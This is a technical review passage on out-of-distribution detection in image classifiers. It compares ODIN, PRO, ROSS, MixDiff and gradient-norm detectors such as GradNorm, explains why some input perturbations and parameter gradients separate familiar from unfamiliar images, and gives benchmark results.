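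The equal-score comparison is the more informative of the two. At T = 1000 the score is approximately a function of the logit gap G, so images with equal scores have nearly equal gaps. Any remaining difference in norm must come from something else, so the pixel step can add information beyond the logit gap. A similar pattern appeared at T = 1, where comparing images with equal scores also removes most of the damping effect of high confidence. The equal-score plots also cover two Wide ResNets.

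These plots cover only networks trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and they show average norms, which do not reveal how much the two groups overlap. The pattern was also reported only for "most" datasets, and cropped LSUN images are probably an exception. The search chose ε = 0 for them, and did so again with a third CIFAR-10 network, as one would expect if their norms were as large as those of the familiar images. Liang and colleagues also set ε to 0 for their digit classifier.

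The advantage of familiar images also seems to shrink when the unfamiliar ones resemble them. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as unfamiliar. The best ε was 0.0002 for the DenseNet and 0.00005 for the larger Wide ResNet, and FPR95 fell by only about two to four percentage points, from 84.1% to 81.1% for the DenseNet. The search also chose T = 1, so the confidence of an already confident familiar image could rise only slightly.

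The best ε can depend on the network even when the data hardly change. The larger Wide ResNet worked best with ε between 0.0024 and 0.0038 when trained on all 100 classes. The same design trained on 80 of them worked best with 0.0004 on the shrunk TinyImageNet images, 0.00005 on the held-out classes and 0.0002 on every other test set. For the DenseNet, the two ranges were almost the same. The first-order account does not predict so large a drop from removing a fifth of the classes. The drop suggests that the difference in slope between familiar and unfamiliar images depends as much on the individual trained network as on the data.

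### Later evidence on the sign

Recent work supports the part of the account that concerns logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the gap between the largest logit and the others was generally wider for familiar inputs in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and in two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Familiar inputs had a higher top logit and lower remaining logits. The paper explains this by modeling the features of an unfamiliar image as a noisy mixture of the features of two known classes, which splits the evidence between them. The finding extends the pattern in U₁, the mean gap that ODIN measures at high temperature, to much larger models. It does not show that the pattern in gradient norms also extends to them, and the identity above is little help here because the CLIP models are vision transformers,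 not ReLU networks.

Several papers state that gradients are larger for unfamiliar inputs, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues measured. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), unfamiliar inputs lie off the learned manifold and often induce larger input gradients. Its formula is the L2 norm of the gradient of the loss at the predicted label, which is ODIN's gradient at T = 1 apart from the sign and the choice of norm. It attributes the observation to the 2021 GradNorm paper, but GradNorm differentiates with respect to the weights, not the input. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) cites earlier work that found larger and more erratic gradients for unfamiliar samples. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes ODIN itself as based on the intuition that unfamiliar inputs may be more sensitive, which is the reverse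 of ODIN's premise.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the results by temperature. At T = 1, unfamiliar images with lower confidence tend to have larger gradients because 1 − p_ŷ is larger. This fits the finding by Novak and colleagues, described in the first section, that the softmax Jacobian was small near training images. Familiar images can still have larger gradients at equal confidence, or at T = 1000. A similar effect probably accounts for some of the results on adversarial inputs, which attackers alter to cause errors. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) found that the average Jacobian norm of an undefended digit classifier was significantly larger at images changed by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Such images sit close to the boundary between two classes, where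 neither probability is near 1.

The number of classes also affects the damping. In Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a perturbation with ε = 0.001 barely changed the MSP of familiar images in a CIFAR-10 classifier, but changed it more in classifiers with more classes. A classifier with many classes is usually less certain, so its top probability can change more. This may be why Liang and colleagues' search sometimes chose T = 1 for noise images with networks trained on 80 or 100 classes, but never with the CIFAR-10 networks.

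Detection results are a less direct test because ODIN combines the pixel step with temperature scaling. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, Liang and colleagues found that ODIN raised a DenseNet's AUROC from 89.0% with the MSP to 89.8%. On the same pair, Chen and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-18's AUROC from 87.2% to 82.2%. ODIN beat the MSP on only one of their six unfamiliar datasets for this network, the handwritten digits. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 81.1% on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD images, compared with 79.9% and 79.3% for ODIN. The pixel step therefore seems to have added nothing there.

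Chen and colleagues' explanation is that ODIN increases the false confidence of near-OOD images while the confidence of familiar images, already high, stays the same. The formula predicts this effect at T = 1. This effect cannot be the reason at T = 1000, because every score is then close to 1/N and has room to rise. If a detector fails at that temperature, either G separates the images badly or the unfamiliar images have norms at least as large as the familiar ones.

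The kind of novelty also matters. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from 173 of the 345 classes in DomainNet, which includes photographs, sketches and quick drawings, and chose ODIN's step size using only familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were quick drawings of the same classes, AUROC rose from 78.8% with the MSP to 96.4% with ODIN, and for sketches it rose from 75.5% to 80.7%. When they were photographs of the other classes, it fell from 75.1% to 69.9%. On this evidence, the premise that familiar images respond more strongly is more reliable for changes in style than for new kinds of object, which are the main target of OOD detection.

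The expansion is also symmetric, so reversing the step lowers the log-score by the same ε‖g‖₁. However, Chen and colleagues report that when a change lowers confidence, unfamiliar images lose more of it than familiar ones.

### Why a large step hurts

Detection gets worse when ε is too large, even though the first-order formula implies that a larger ε always widens the gap between images with different gradient norms. Liang and colleagues attribute the decline to the second-order and higher terms of the expansion, which grow faster than ε and eventually outweigh the linear term.

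In a ReLU network, these terms arise when a large step turns some units on and others off, because the network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active. ODIN computes the gradient once, at the original image, so beyond this linear region it uses a gradient that no longer applies. Etmann and colleagues note that in practice these regions usually end before the nearest decision boundary, although the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary remained fairly realistic for their ImageNet networks.

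Image B in the table shows how badly the linear estimate can fail. Its gradient is (−1, 3), so a step meant to lower G raises x₁ and lowers x₂. With ε = 0.1, G falls from 2.8 to 2.4, matching the linear estimate. Beyond that point, h₁ switches on and G rises. At ε = 0.3, the image is (0.5, 0.7) and G is 3.2, higher than at the start, while the linear estimate is 1.6. Chen and colleagues found that the scores of many unfamiliar images also rose in a real classifier after a large step against the gradient. Once the gradient's direction no longer determines whether the score rises, the gain no longer measures the gradient norm at the original image.

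A large step can also change the predicted class. ODIN takes the maximum probability after the step, whichever class it belongs to, so an unfamiliar image may get a high score for a class the network did not originally predict.

Hsu and colleagues choose the ε that gives familiar images the highest total score. If the linear formula held at every step size, the total would keep rising with ε and this rule would always pick the largest value available. It can pick a smaller value only if the formula fails at larger steps, so its choice tends to be near the edge of the range where the first-order explanation applies, or past it. This is also why it makes sense to halve the chosen value if it overshoots, as they suggest.

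With the step size chosen by this rule, ODIN had a higher AUROC than the MSP on all eight unfamiliar datasets for a CIFAR-100 DenseNet. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it had a higher AUROC only on house numbers and noise, and a lower one on all five TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN sets. The grid of step sizes may also explain this difference. Its smallest value, 0.0025, is well within the range that Liang and colleagues selected for CIFAR-100 but larger than any they selected for a CIFAR-10 network (0 to 0.0016).

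## Detectors that test how easily confidence can be lowered

Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, reverses ODIN's pixel step. It searches around each image for the lowest score it can find and uses that as the detection score, assuming that the model's confidence drops more easily on unfamiliar images.

### The algorithm

PRO can start from any detection score g that has a gradient. Its settings are the step size ε and the number of steps K.

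1. Compute the score g(x₀) of the original image x₀ and record it.
2. Backpropagate from the score to the pixels and move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε · sign(∇g(xₜ)).
3. Compute and record the score of the new image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a fresh gradient each time, until there are K new images.
5. Return the lowest of the K + 1 recorded scores.

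Step 5 is necessary because a step against the gradient can raise the score, as it did for image B in the previous section. That image starts with a logit gap of 2.80, and four steps of 0.09 change it to 2.44, 2.72, 2.18 and 1.72 in turn. The second step switches on the network's other unit and raises the gap. The third step uses a new gradient that includes this unit, and the gap falls again. If the search stopped after two steps, PRO would return 2.44, not 2.72.

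With K = 5, PRO needs six forward passes and five backward passes per image, while ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass. PRO needs no retraining and no training data.

Chen and colleagues applied PRO to the MSP with and without temperature scaling, to the negative entropy of the probabilities, and to a generalised entropy score called GEN:

GEN(x) = −Σⱼ pⱼ^γ (1 − pⱼ)^γ

With γ = 0.1, the GEN setting for CIFAR-10, a class with a probability of 0.1% adds 0.50 to the sum and a class with 1% adds 0.63. GEN therefore depends strongly on how many other classes have even a small probability, which hardly affects the MSP.

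### What the robustness argument proves

Chen and colleagues expected PRO to work best on adversarially trained networks, which learn from the worst small change to each training image that an attack can find. Suppose this training keeps the average worst-case loss on familiar images below L. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the image's correct class, so the lowest log p that an attack can force averages more than −L. By Jensen's inequality, the average of p is at least the exponential of the average of log p, so the lowest p averages more than exp(−L), which is 61% for L = 0.5.

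The derivation assumes that the network predicts the correct class, but the bound holds without this assumption because the top probability is never lower than the probability of the correct class.

However, the bound limits only the average loss, and a detector's false alarms come from the familiar images whose probability falls unusually far. If nine in ten familiar images kept a probability of 100% and the tenth fell to 0.7%, the average loss would still be just under 0.5.

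The argument also doesn't prove that the network is fragile on unfamiliar images. Chen and colleagues reason that training doesn't encourage robustness on these images because it never includes them, but the network could still be robust on them. A network that reacted weakly to small changes in every image would satisfy the bound, and PRO would gain nothing. Near-OOD images seem especially likely to share the robustness of the familiar images they resemble.

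The evidence about unfamiliar images is therefore empirical. In a robust CIFAR-10 network and in ordinary ones, a single step lowered the MSP more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

The experiments also don't test the theorem's premise directly. Chen and colleagues chose their robust networks mainly from a public ranking of how well networks resist common corruptions such as blur and noise. A network that resists these can still have a high loss under the worst possible change.

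### Results on CIFAR-10 and on larger problems

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18, averaged over three training runs, with a single robust network. They used the OpenOOD benchmark, so their FPR95 probably uses the opposite convention to Liang and colleagues'. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, first for CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set and then averaged over all six unfamiliar datasets.

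| Detector | Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, average | Robust, CIFAR-100 | Robust, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.1 | 37.2 | 44.9 | 32.9 |
| ODIN | 77.0 | 63.8 | 75.5 | 68.7 |
| GEN | 58.8 | 41.0 | 60.0 | 42.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 37.6 | 27.5 | 45.5 | 30.0 |
| PRO with MSP | 38.2 | 31.4 | 30.9 | 26.4 |
| PRO with GEN | 37.4 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 19.8 |

The nearest-neighbour detector uses no gradients and rejects an image whose feature vector lies far from those of the training images. On the ordinary network it matched PRO on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 89.7% against 89.5% for PRO with GEN, and it was slightly better on average. It needs stored training features but only one pass through the network, so it takes less computation than PRO when the training data are available.

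PRO was clearly ahead on the robust network, but that network seems to have been a favourable case. Chen and colleagues also tested three other robust CIFAR-10 networks. Across all four, PRO with GEN had an FPR95 between 29.4% and 33.9% on CIFAR-100, while the MSP ranged from 27.8% to 44.9%. The 27.8% came from an ensemble of compressed networks and was the lowest FPR95 of any detector on this pair of datasets. Every version of PRO had a higher FPR95 than the MSP on that ensemble, although PRO with the entropy score had a better AUROC (92.5% against 91.7%). How much PRO helps therefore depends largely on how badly the MSP does on the same network.

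PRO helps less when there are more classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it raised the near-OOD FPR95 of the MSP from 54.8% to 56.1%, while AUROC rose from 80.3% to 80.8%. On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, it lowered the near-OOD FPR95 of the MSP from 65.7% to 65.0% and raised its AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9%. Temperature scaling, which does not perturb the pixels, had an FPR95 of 64.5%. On far-OOD images, PRO raised the FPR95 of the MSP from 51.5% to 52.9% and that of GEN from 35.6% to 37.2%.

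Networks trained with PixMix, a form of data augmentation, gained somewhat more. PRO lowered the near-OOD FPR95 of the entropy score from 64.7% to 61.7%.

For the temperature-scaled MSP on ImageNet, the listed settings are T = 10 and a single step of 0.00001, which is practically no perturbation. On the ordinary network, this method scores 67.5% on near-OOD inputs, almost the same as the 67.8% from the largest logit alone.

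Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to familiar images becoming less robust. In their ImageNet plots, the scores of many familiar images barely changed, but a notable share fell sharply. They also chose ε and K on the benchmark's own evaluation set, which matters for the comparison of detectors later in this report.

### Why ODIN and PRO can both seem right

If the first-order account holds, the images whose scores rise most after ODIN's step also have the largest drops after the reverse step. A small step that improves detection in one direction should therefore harm it in the other, given the same network, score and unfamiliar images.

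Both premises can be true of the same network, because Liang and colleagues measured gradients at T = 1000, while the MSP in PRO's plots saturates. For example, with two classes, the logits might differ by 7 for a familiar image and by 2 for an unfamiliar one. If familiar images react more strongly, as ODIN assumes, a step might change the first difference by 1.5 and the second by 1.

| | Original | After raising | After lowering |
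|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, familiar image | 7 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Lead, unfamiliar image | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Difference in lead | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| MSP at T = 1, familiar image | 99.9% | 99.98% | 99.6% |
| MSP at T = 1, unfamiliar image | 88.1% | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| Difference in MSP | 11.8 points | 4.7 points | 26.5 points |

At a very high temperature the score follows the lead, so a perturbation that raises confidence widens the difference between the two images' scores, and one that lowers confidence narrows it. At T = 1 the opposite happens because the familiar image's softmax is saturated. The slope of the probability with respect to the lead is p(1 − p), which is 0.0009 for the familiar image and 0.105 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar image's probability barely changes even though its lead changes more.

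The middle column shows the rise in false confidence that Chen and colleagues blame for ODIN's failures on near-OOD images. But a narrower difference in MSP does not necessarily make detection worse, because detection depends only on how the images are ranked. With two classes, MSP ranks images by their lead at every temperature. If an unfamiliar image has a lead of 4 and a familiar one has a lead of 4.2, lowering them by the same 1 and 1.5 respectively gives 3 and 2.7, which reverses a correct ranking. A plot showing that unfamiliar images lose more probability therefore does not prove that PRO will rank images better. For that, unfamiliar images have to lose more than familiar images that start with a similar score.

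Whether they do depends on the unfamiliar data. Chen and colleagues ran both detectors on the same networks, and the table gives the FPR95 for two of the far-OOD sets.

| Network and unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN | PRO with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNeXt, handwritten digits | 13.7% | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNeXt, house numbers | 27.9% | 77.2% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, handwritten digits | 57.2% | 45.9% | 62.4% |
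| CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, house numbers | 59.1% | 67.4% | 48.3% |

Raising confidence improves detection of digits and lowering it hurts, but the reverse is true for house numbers. On these networks, digits seem to react less than familiar photographs, and house numbers more. ODIN's temperature accounts for part of the difference. On the ResNeXt, the largest logit alone, which like ODIN's temperature-scaled score does not saturate, had an FPR95 of 6.6% on digits and 36.0% on house numbers. The rest of ODIN's change is still large on both.

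The network probably matters too. For PRO on the temperature-scaled MSP, the settings listed for CIFAR-10 are T = 1000 and five steps of 0.001. Saturation has no effect at that temperature, but PRO still had an FPR95 of 41.9% on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary ResNet-18, against 53.1% for the MSP and 66.6% for the energy score. The logits of near-OOD images seem to fall more easily than those of familiar images in that network. Liang and colleagues measured the reverse in a CIFAR-10 DenseNet for most of their unfamiliar datasets. Because the two experiments used different networks and different unfamiliar images, they do not show which difference caused the opposite results.

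### Random noise instead of gradients

A detector can also measure how much the score varies under random changes to the input, which needs no gradient. In contour plots of a few example images, Chen and colleagues found that the MSP varied less around familiar images than around unfamiliar ones, even in random directions.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, built a detector called ROSS on this idea. It adds Gaussian noise to an image 25 times and computes a base score, such as GEN, for each noisy copy. It then takes the median m of these scores and their median absolute deviation d, a measure of spread. A threshold s marks the level that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed. The final score is

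S = min(s, m) + max(0, m − s) · (1 + λ/d)

The spread affects an image's score only if the median m exceeds the threshold s. With λ = 0.05 and s = 0.6, an image with m = 0.8 scores 1.8 if its spread is 0.01 and 0.9 if its spread is 0.1. An image with m = 0.4 scores 0.4 whatever its spread. Stoica and colleagues added this condition because some far-OOD images have low but very stable scores.

The evidence that the spread helps detection is weak. With GEN as the base score and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the spread alone had an average AUROC of 70.5%, against 83.7% for the median alone and 84.7% for ROSS. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the spread alone reached 34% and 38%, worse than chance. The scores of familiar images must therefore have varied more under noise than those of unfamiliar images, the reverse of the hypothesis. ROSS performed almost the same as the median alone on these two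 datasets.

The amount of noise matters more than the formula. On CIFAR-10, ROSS had an average FPR95 of 45.8% with the default noise of 0.1 and 32.2% with noise of 0.025. On the same benchmark and type of network, Chen and colleagues measured 41.0% for plain GEN and 29.6% for PRO with GEN. With the right noise level, a detector that doesn't use gradients can come close to PRO on CIFAR-10, although the results come from two different papers.

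Stoica and colleagues chose the larger noise to resist attacks on the detector. One attack lowers the scores of familiar images so that the detector rejects them, and the other raises the scores of unfamiliar images so that it accepts them. They argue that PRO resists the first attack better, and that ODIN, which raises scores, resists the second better.

On CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, ODIN's AUROC was 27.8% under the lowering attack and 31.4% under the raising one, compared with 32.4% and 21.8% for the MSP. ODIN therefore hurt under the lowering attack and helped under the raising one, as Stoica and colleagues predicted. On CIFAR-10, however, PRO improved GEN under both attacks, from 52.4% to 71.9% and from 24.1% to 41.3%. The best version of ROSS reached 57% to 58% under both attacks on CIFAR-100. These attacks targeted the underlying score without the noise.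 Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, but that attack was weaker.

### Comparing an image with its transformed copies

*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) presents MixDiff, a detector that blends the input with another image and measures how much the model's uncertainty grows. It blends the same image into known images of the predicted class, then adds the average difference in uncertainty between the blended input and these blended images to the base score.

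In an example from the MixDiff paper, a model mistakes a photograph of a train for a bus. Blending in a camel lowers the model's confidence in "bus" far more for the train than for a real bus. The comparison with real buses corrects for the change in confidence that the blend would cause for any bus image. MixDiff needs only the model's outputs, so unlike ODIN and PRO, it also works with a remote model.

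The MixDiff paper reports that, in tests with CLIP, the method improved every output-based score tried on every dataset. Its theorem shows only that, for a two-class linear classifier, some blending image exists that exposes an overconfident unfamiliar input, not that a randomly picked image will do so. In practice, MixDiff blends each input with whatever other inputs are in the same batch.

Perturbation responses are useful only if they contain information that the original output lacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make this condition precise for detecting classification errors. If a change to the image moves the logits by a vector Δ, the predicted class can change only if the gap between the two largest logits is at most √2 · ‖Δ‖₂. For example, a displacement of length 2 cannot change the prediction if the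 gap is 3, because √2 · 2 ≈ 2.83. Whether the prediction changes depends on the gap, which can be computed from the original output, and on the displacement. If the displacement is independent of correctness among images with the same logits, then combining the gap and the displacement cannot detect errors better than the original logits can. The same proof applies to detecting unfamiliar inputs, with "familiar" in place of "correct".

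They tested the condition for errors by comparing images with similar gaps. The size of the displacement separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 51.5%, almost chance. They did not run this matched comparison on unfamiliar images, but did measure detection directly.

Their score combines how often the predicted class survives six mild alterations (rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression) with how much the confidence changes. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, it had an AUROC of 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 84.1% on house numbers, compared with 85.3% and 89.0% for the MSP. They predicted before the experiment that the score would not beat the MSP on near-OOD images.

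Noise alone unexpectedly did better than all six changes together. A score from the noise copy alone reached 91.0% on house numbers and beat the MSP in 39 of 42 runs. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, it reached 84.6%, still slightly below the MSP.

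## Scores from the size of the parameter gradient

Unlike ODIN and PRO, which shift the image, another group of post-hoc detectors calculates how far one training step on the unmodified image would move the network's weights.

In ordinary training, each step changes a weight w by −η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, the length of the step is proportional to the length of the parameter gradient. A detector can compute this gradient for a new image.

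1. Run the network and compute the class probabilities p.
2. Choose a target t that does not require the true label, and compute the loss between p and t.
3. Backpropagate the loss to all the weights or to a chosen layer.
4. Return a norm of the gradient, such as the L1 norm or the L2 norm (the Euclidean length).

The detector never carries out the training step, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

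### Two opposite predictions

*Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) uses the predicted class as the target. It describes a large gradient norm as "re-learning-stress", meaning that the network would need major changes to fit the prediction if it were true.

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, also expected larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs, but used a target that the network had never seen in training. Their confounding label marks several classes as correct, or none. Suppose a classifier of dogs and horses has to learn the label "car". If the image shows a dog, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the new label, whereas an unfamiliar image also requires new features, so Lee and AlRegib expect a larger update.

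*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with handwritten digits. A network trained only on 0 and 6 has learned curves but not straight lines, so it cannot represent a 1 accurately. A network also trained on 7 has already learned straight lines, so it should need less change to represent a 1.

The weak point is the inference that an input needing more change to the weights has a larger gradient. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights. It determines the length of the first update step, which may be short even if the network is far from representing the image well. Missing features can also make the gradient smaller, because weaker activations shrink the last-layer derivatives.

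In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li expected the opposite, that familiar images would have larger gradients. Their detector, GradNorm, uses a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability. They expected larger gradients because the network's predictions for familiar images tend to concentrate on one class and so are further from uniform.

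### How the target sets the sign

The cross-entropy derivative given earlier has the same form for every last-layer weight. At T = 1, for the weight that links feature i to class k, it is

∂L/∂Wᵢₖ = (pₖ − tₖ) · zᵢ

The target affects the gradient only through the difference pₖ − tₖ. A confident prediction is close to a target that puts all the probability on the predicted class, and far from a uniform target. The table applies this to the cat photograph and the fox from the first section, and gives the L1 norm of the gradient over all nine last-layer weights.

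| Target | Cat (familiar) | Fox (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.021 | 0.23 |
| One-third for every class | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Every class marked correct, binary cross-entropy | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| The network's own probabilities | 0 | 0 |

The third row uses the label from Lee and AlRegib's detection experiments. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and the row is calculated on the usual assumption for this loss, that each logit has its own logistic function. If the probabilities come from a softmax instead, the loss has the same gradient as GradNorm's, up to sign. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) treats the two methods as using the same loss despite their conflicting rationales. With either logistic functions or a softmax, the cat has the larger last-layer gradient, contrary to Lee and AlRegib's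 hypothesis.

In the last row, pₖ − tₖ is zero for every class and every image, so the gradient can't distinguish one image from another. Igoe and colleagues still measured average AUROCs of 72.5% for this score with the whole network and 74.1% with the last layer. If they computed the average over the labels exactly, the differences between scores must have come from rounding errors.

Huang and colleagues compared the first two targets on a network trained on ImageNet. Familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones when the target was uniform and smaller gradients when it was the predicted class, as the formula implies. The predicted class was also much worse for detection. On SUN, a set of scene photographs, its FPR95 was about 95%, which is what random guessing would give, compared with 46.5% for the uniform target.

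The formula suggests why. With the predicted class as the target, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute features multiplied by 2(1 − MSP). Familiar images tend to have larger features but a smaller 1 − MSP, so the two factors push the norm in opposite directions. With the uniform target, both factors tend to be larger for familiar images.

The conflict is sometimes less damaging. Oberdiek and colleagues trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and computed the gradient using the predicted class as the label. In separating correctly classified digits from letters, the L2 norm of the gradient had an AUROC of 87.3%, close to the MSP's 87.6%. In separating them from uniform noise, it had 91.1%, against 93.0% for the MSP.

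Some later work gets the sign of GradNorm's score wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, discussed earlier, describes GradNorm with the wrong sign, the wrong target and the wrong differentiated variable. Reversing the sign of GradNorm's actual score would lower its average AUROC on ImageNet from 86.3% to 13.7%. The definitions in *DAVIS* (2026), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) match the original. The last of these extends gradient norms to detecting unfamiliar documents in a search system.

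### GradNorm on ImageNet

GradNorm's loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the uniform distribution u and the prediction p. With C classes,

D(u ‖ p) = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ − log C

The constant log C has no gradient, so the loss is equivalent to the average cross-entropy over all possible labels. The score is the L1 norm of its gradient with respect to the last-layer weights:

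S(x) = Σᵢ Σₖ |∂D(u ‖ p)/∂Wᵢₖ|

A higher score means a more familiar input. Because the score uses only the last layer, the detector needs one forward pass and very little extra computation. It also needs no training data or examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The divergence itself could serve as a score. At T = 1 it equals the energy score minus the average logit, up to a constant. Huang and colleagues found that the gradient norm detected unfamiliar images much better than the divergence did.

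Their main experiment used a 101-layer ResNet trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures, and showed categories that ImageNet does not contain. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent.

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.7 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 50.0 |
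| SUN | 80.0 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Places | 81.4 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 60.9 |
| Textures | 82.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 61.4 |
| Average | 77.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 54.7 |

GradNorm had a lower FPR95 than these three detectors on all four datasets, and its average was 16 points below that of the energy score. The gain in AUROC was smaller. GradNorm averaged 86.3% against 82.7% for energy, and on iNaturalist it reached 90.3% against 89.4% for ODIN. The Mahalanobis detector, which Huang and colleagues also tested, had a lower FPR95 than GradNorm on Textures, at 52.2%, but averaged 81.7% across the four datasets. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, GradNorm still accepted more than half of the out-of-distribution images on average.

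Huang and colleagues found that the pixel step did not help on ImageNet and set ε to 0, so the ODIN column tests only temperature scaling at a temperature of 1000, not ODIN's use of gradients.

With a DenseNet-121, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 41.0%, compared with 51.3% for the energy score, but its AUROC was less than one point higher. Detection was worse in larger models from the same family as the main network.

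Results on small images varied more by dataset. With a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 28.4%, compared with 39.1% for ODIN and 39.7% for energy. Most of the gain came from images of house numbers, where its FPR95 was 17.8%, compared with 49.8% for energy. On scene photographs it did worse than energy, with an FPR95 of 57.9% against 46.5%, and its AUROC was slightly below that of the MSP. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC on the same scenes was 66.0%, compared with 73.0% for energy and 69.1% for the MSP.

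Huang and colleagues ran ODIN with a step size of 0.004 on both CIFAR networks. This is the largest value that Liang and colleagues searched and more than twice any value they selected for a CIFAR-10 network, so it may have put ODIN at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10.

### The choice of layer

Huang and colleagues also computed GradNorm on the ImageNet network with other sets of weights. The average FPR95 was 73.5% for the first of the network's four blocks, 65.1% for the fourth and 69.4% for all the weights. The last layer alone gave 54.7%, almost 15 points better than all the weights.

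This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradients measure how many new features a network needs, because the layers that extract features were the least informative. Familiar images also tended to have larger gradients throughout the network, whereas that idea predicts larger gradients for unfamiliar images. Every block had an AUROC of at least 76% when larger norms were counted as familiar.

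Lee and AlRegib had found the opposite. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured the squared L2 norm of the gradient separately for each set of weights and biases. The norms were mostly smaller for MNIST test images than for house numbers, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and LSUN. The loss values overlapped across the datasets, which Lee and AlRegib take as evidence that gradients contain more information than the loss. But their plots show averages per class, so they do not show how much individual images overlap.

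Two differences might explain the conflict. First, MNIST shows simple digits on a plain background, while the other sets contain colour photographs. The derivative for a first-layer weight is a sum of terms proportional to pixel values, so brightness and contrast alone can change the gradient norm in that layer. Second, the last-layer formula does not determine the gradients of earlier layers, which depend on the activations entering each layer and on the slopes of all the layers above.

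Igoe and colleagues challenged the feature-learning explanation more directly. A network can fit a uniform target for a single image without learning what the image shows, because it only has to change its output for that image and its outputs for other images are unconstrained. A large gradient therefore cannot show that the network lacks the right features.

They then designed a loss that should require real learning. It combines the new image, labelled with the network's own prediction, and one correctly labelled training image from each known class. If the explanation were right, the gradient over the whole network should detect unfamiliar images better than the gradient of the last layer alone. Instead, the last layer did better, with an average AUROC of 92.5% against 78.7% for the whole network over six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

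The test is limited because all six pairings are far-OOD and the whole-network result varied between them with a standard deviation of 22 points. A norm over every weight may also hide a useful signal in one middle layer among many uninformative ones. But no experiment here shows that including the feature-extracting layers improves a plain gradient norm, and the ImageNet ablation suggests that it makes detection worse.

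### The choice of norm and temperature

The L1 norm matters as much to GradNorm's performance as the gradient does. Replacing it with the L2 norm raised the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 54.7% to 76.8%, about the same as the MSP's. This 22-point increase is larger than the 16-point difference between GradNorm and the energy score. Using the largest single derivative as the score gave an FPR95 of 83.6%.

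Huang and colleagues suggest that higher-order norms give too much weight to the largest derivatives. Suppose one familiar image has a probability of 1 for a single ImageNet class, while another has 0.5 for one class and 0.05 for each of ten similar classes. If their features are the same, their L1 scores are nearly identical, in a ratio of 1.998 to 1.978, but the L2 score of the second image is only about half that of the first. With a uniform target, the L2 norm therefore gives lower scores to familiar images that resemble several known classes. Such images must be common when there are 1,000 classes.

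The best norm varied between datasets. Raising each derivative to the power 0.8 instead of 1 cut the FPR95 on Textures from 61.4% to 33.4%, but increased it on iNaturalist from 50.0% to 66.3%. The averages were close, at 55.8% and 54.7%.

FPR95 also varied with the temperature T. It was 67.0% at T = 0.5, 54.7% at T = 1, 55.2% at T = 2 and 63.1% at T = 4, and levelled off at about 71% from T = 128 upwards. T = 2 was better than T = 1 on both scene datasets and worse on the other two.

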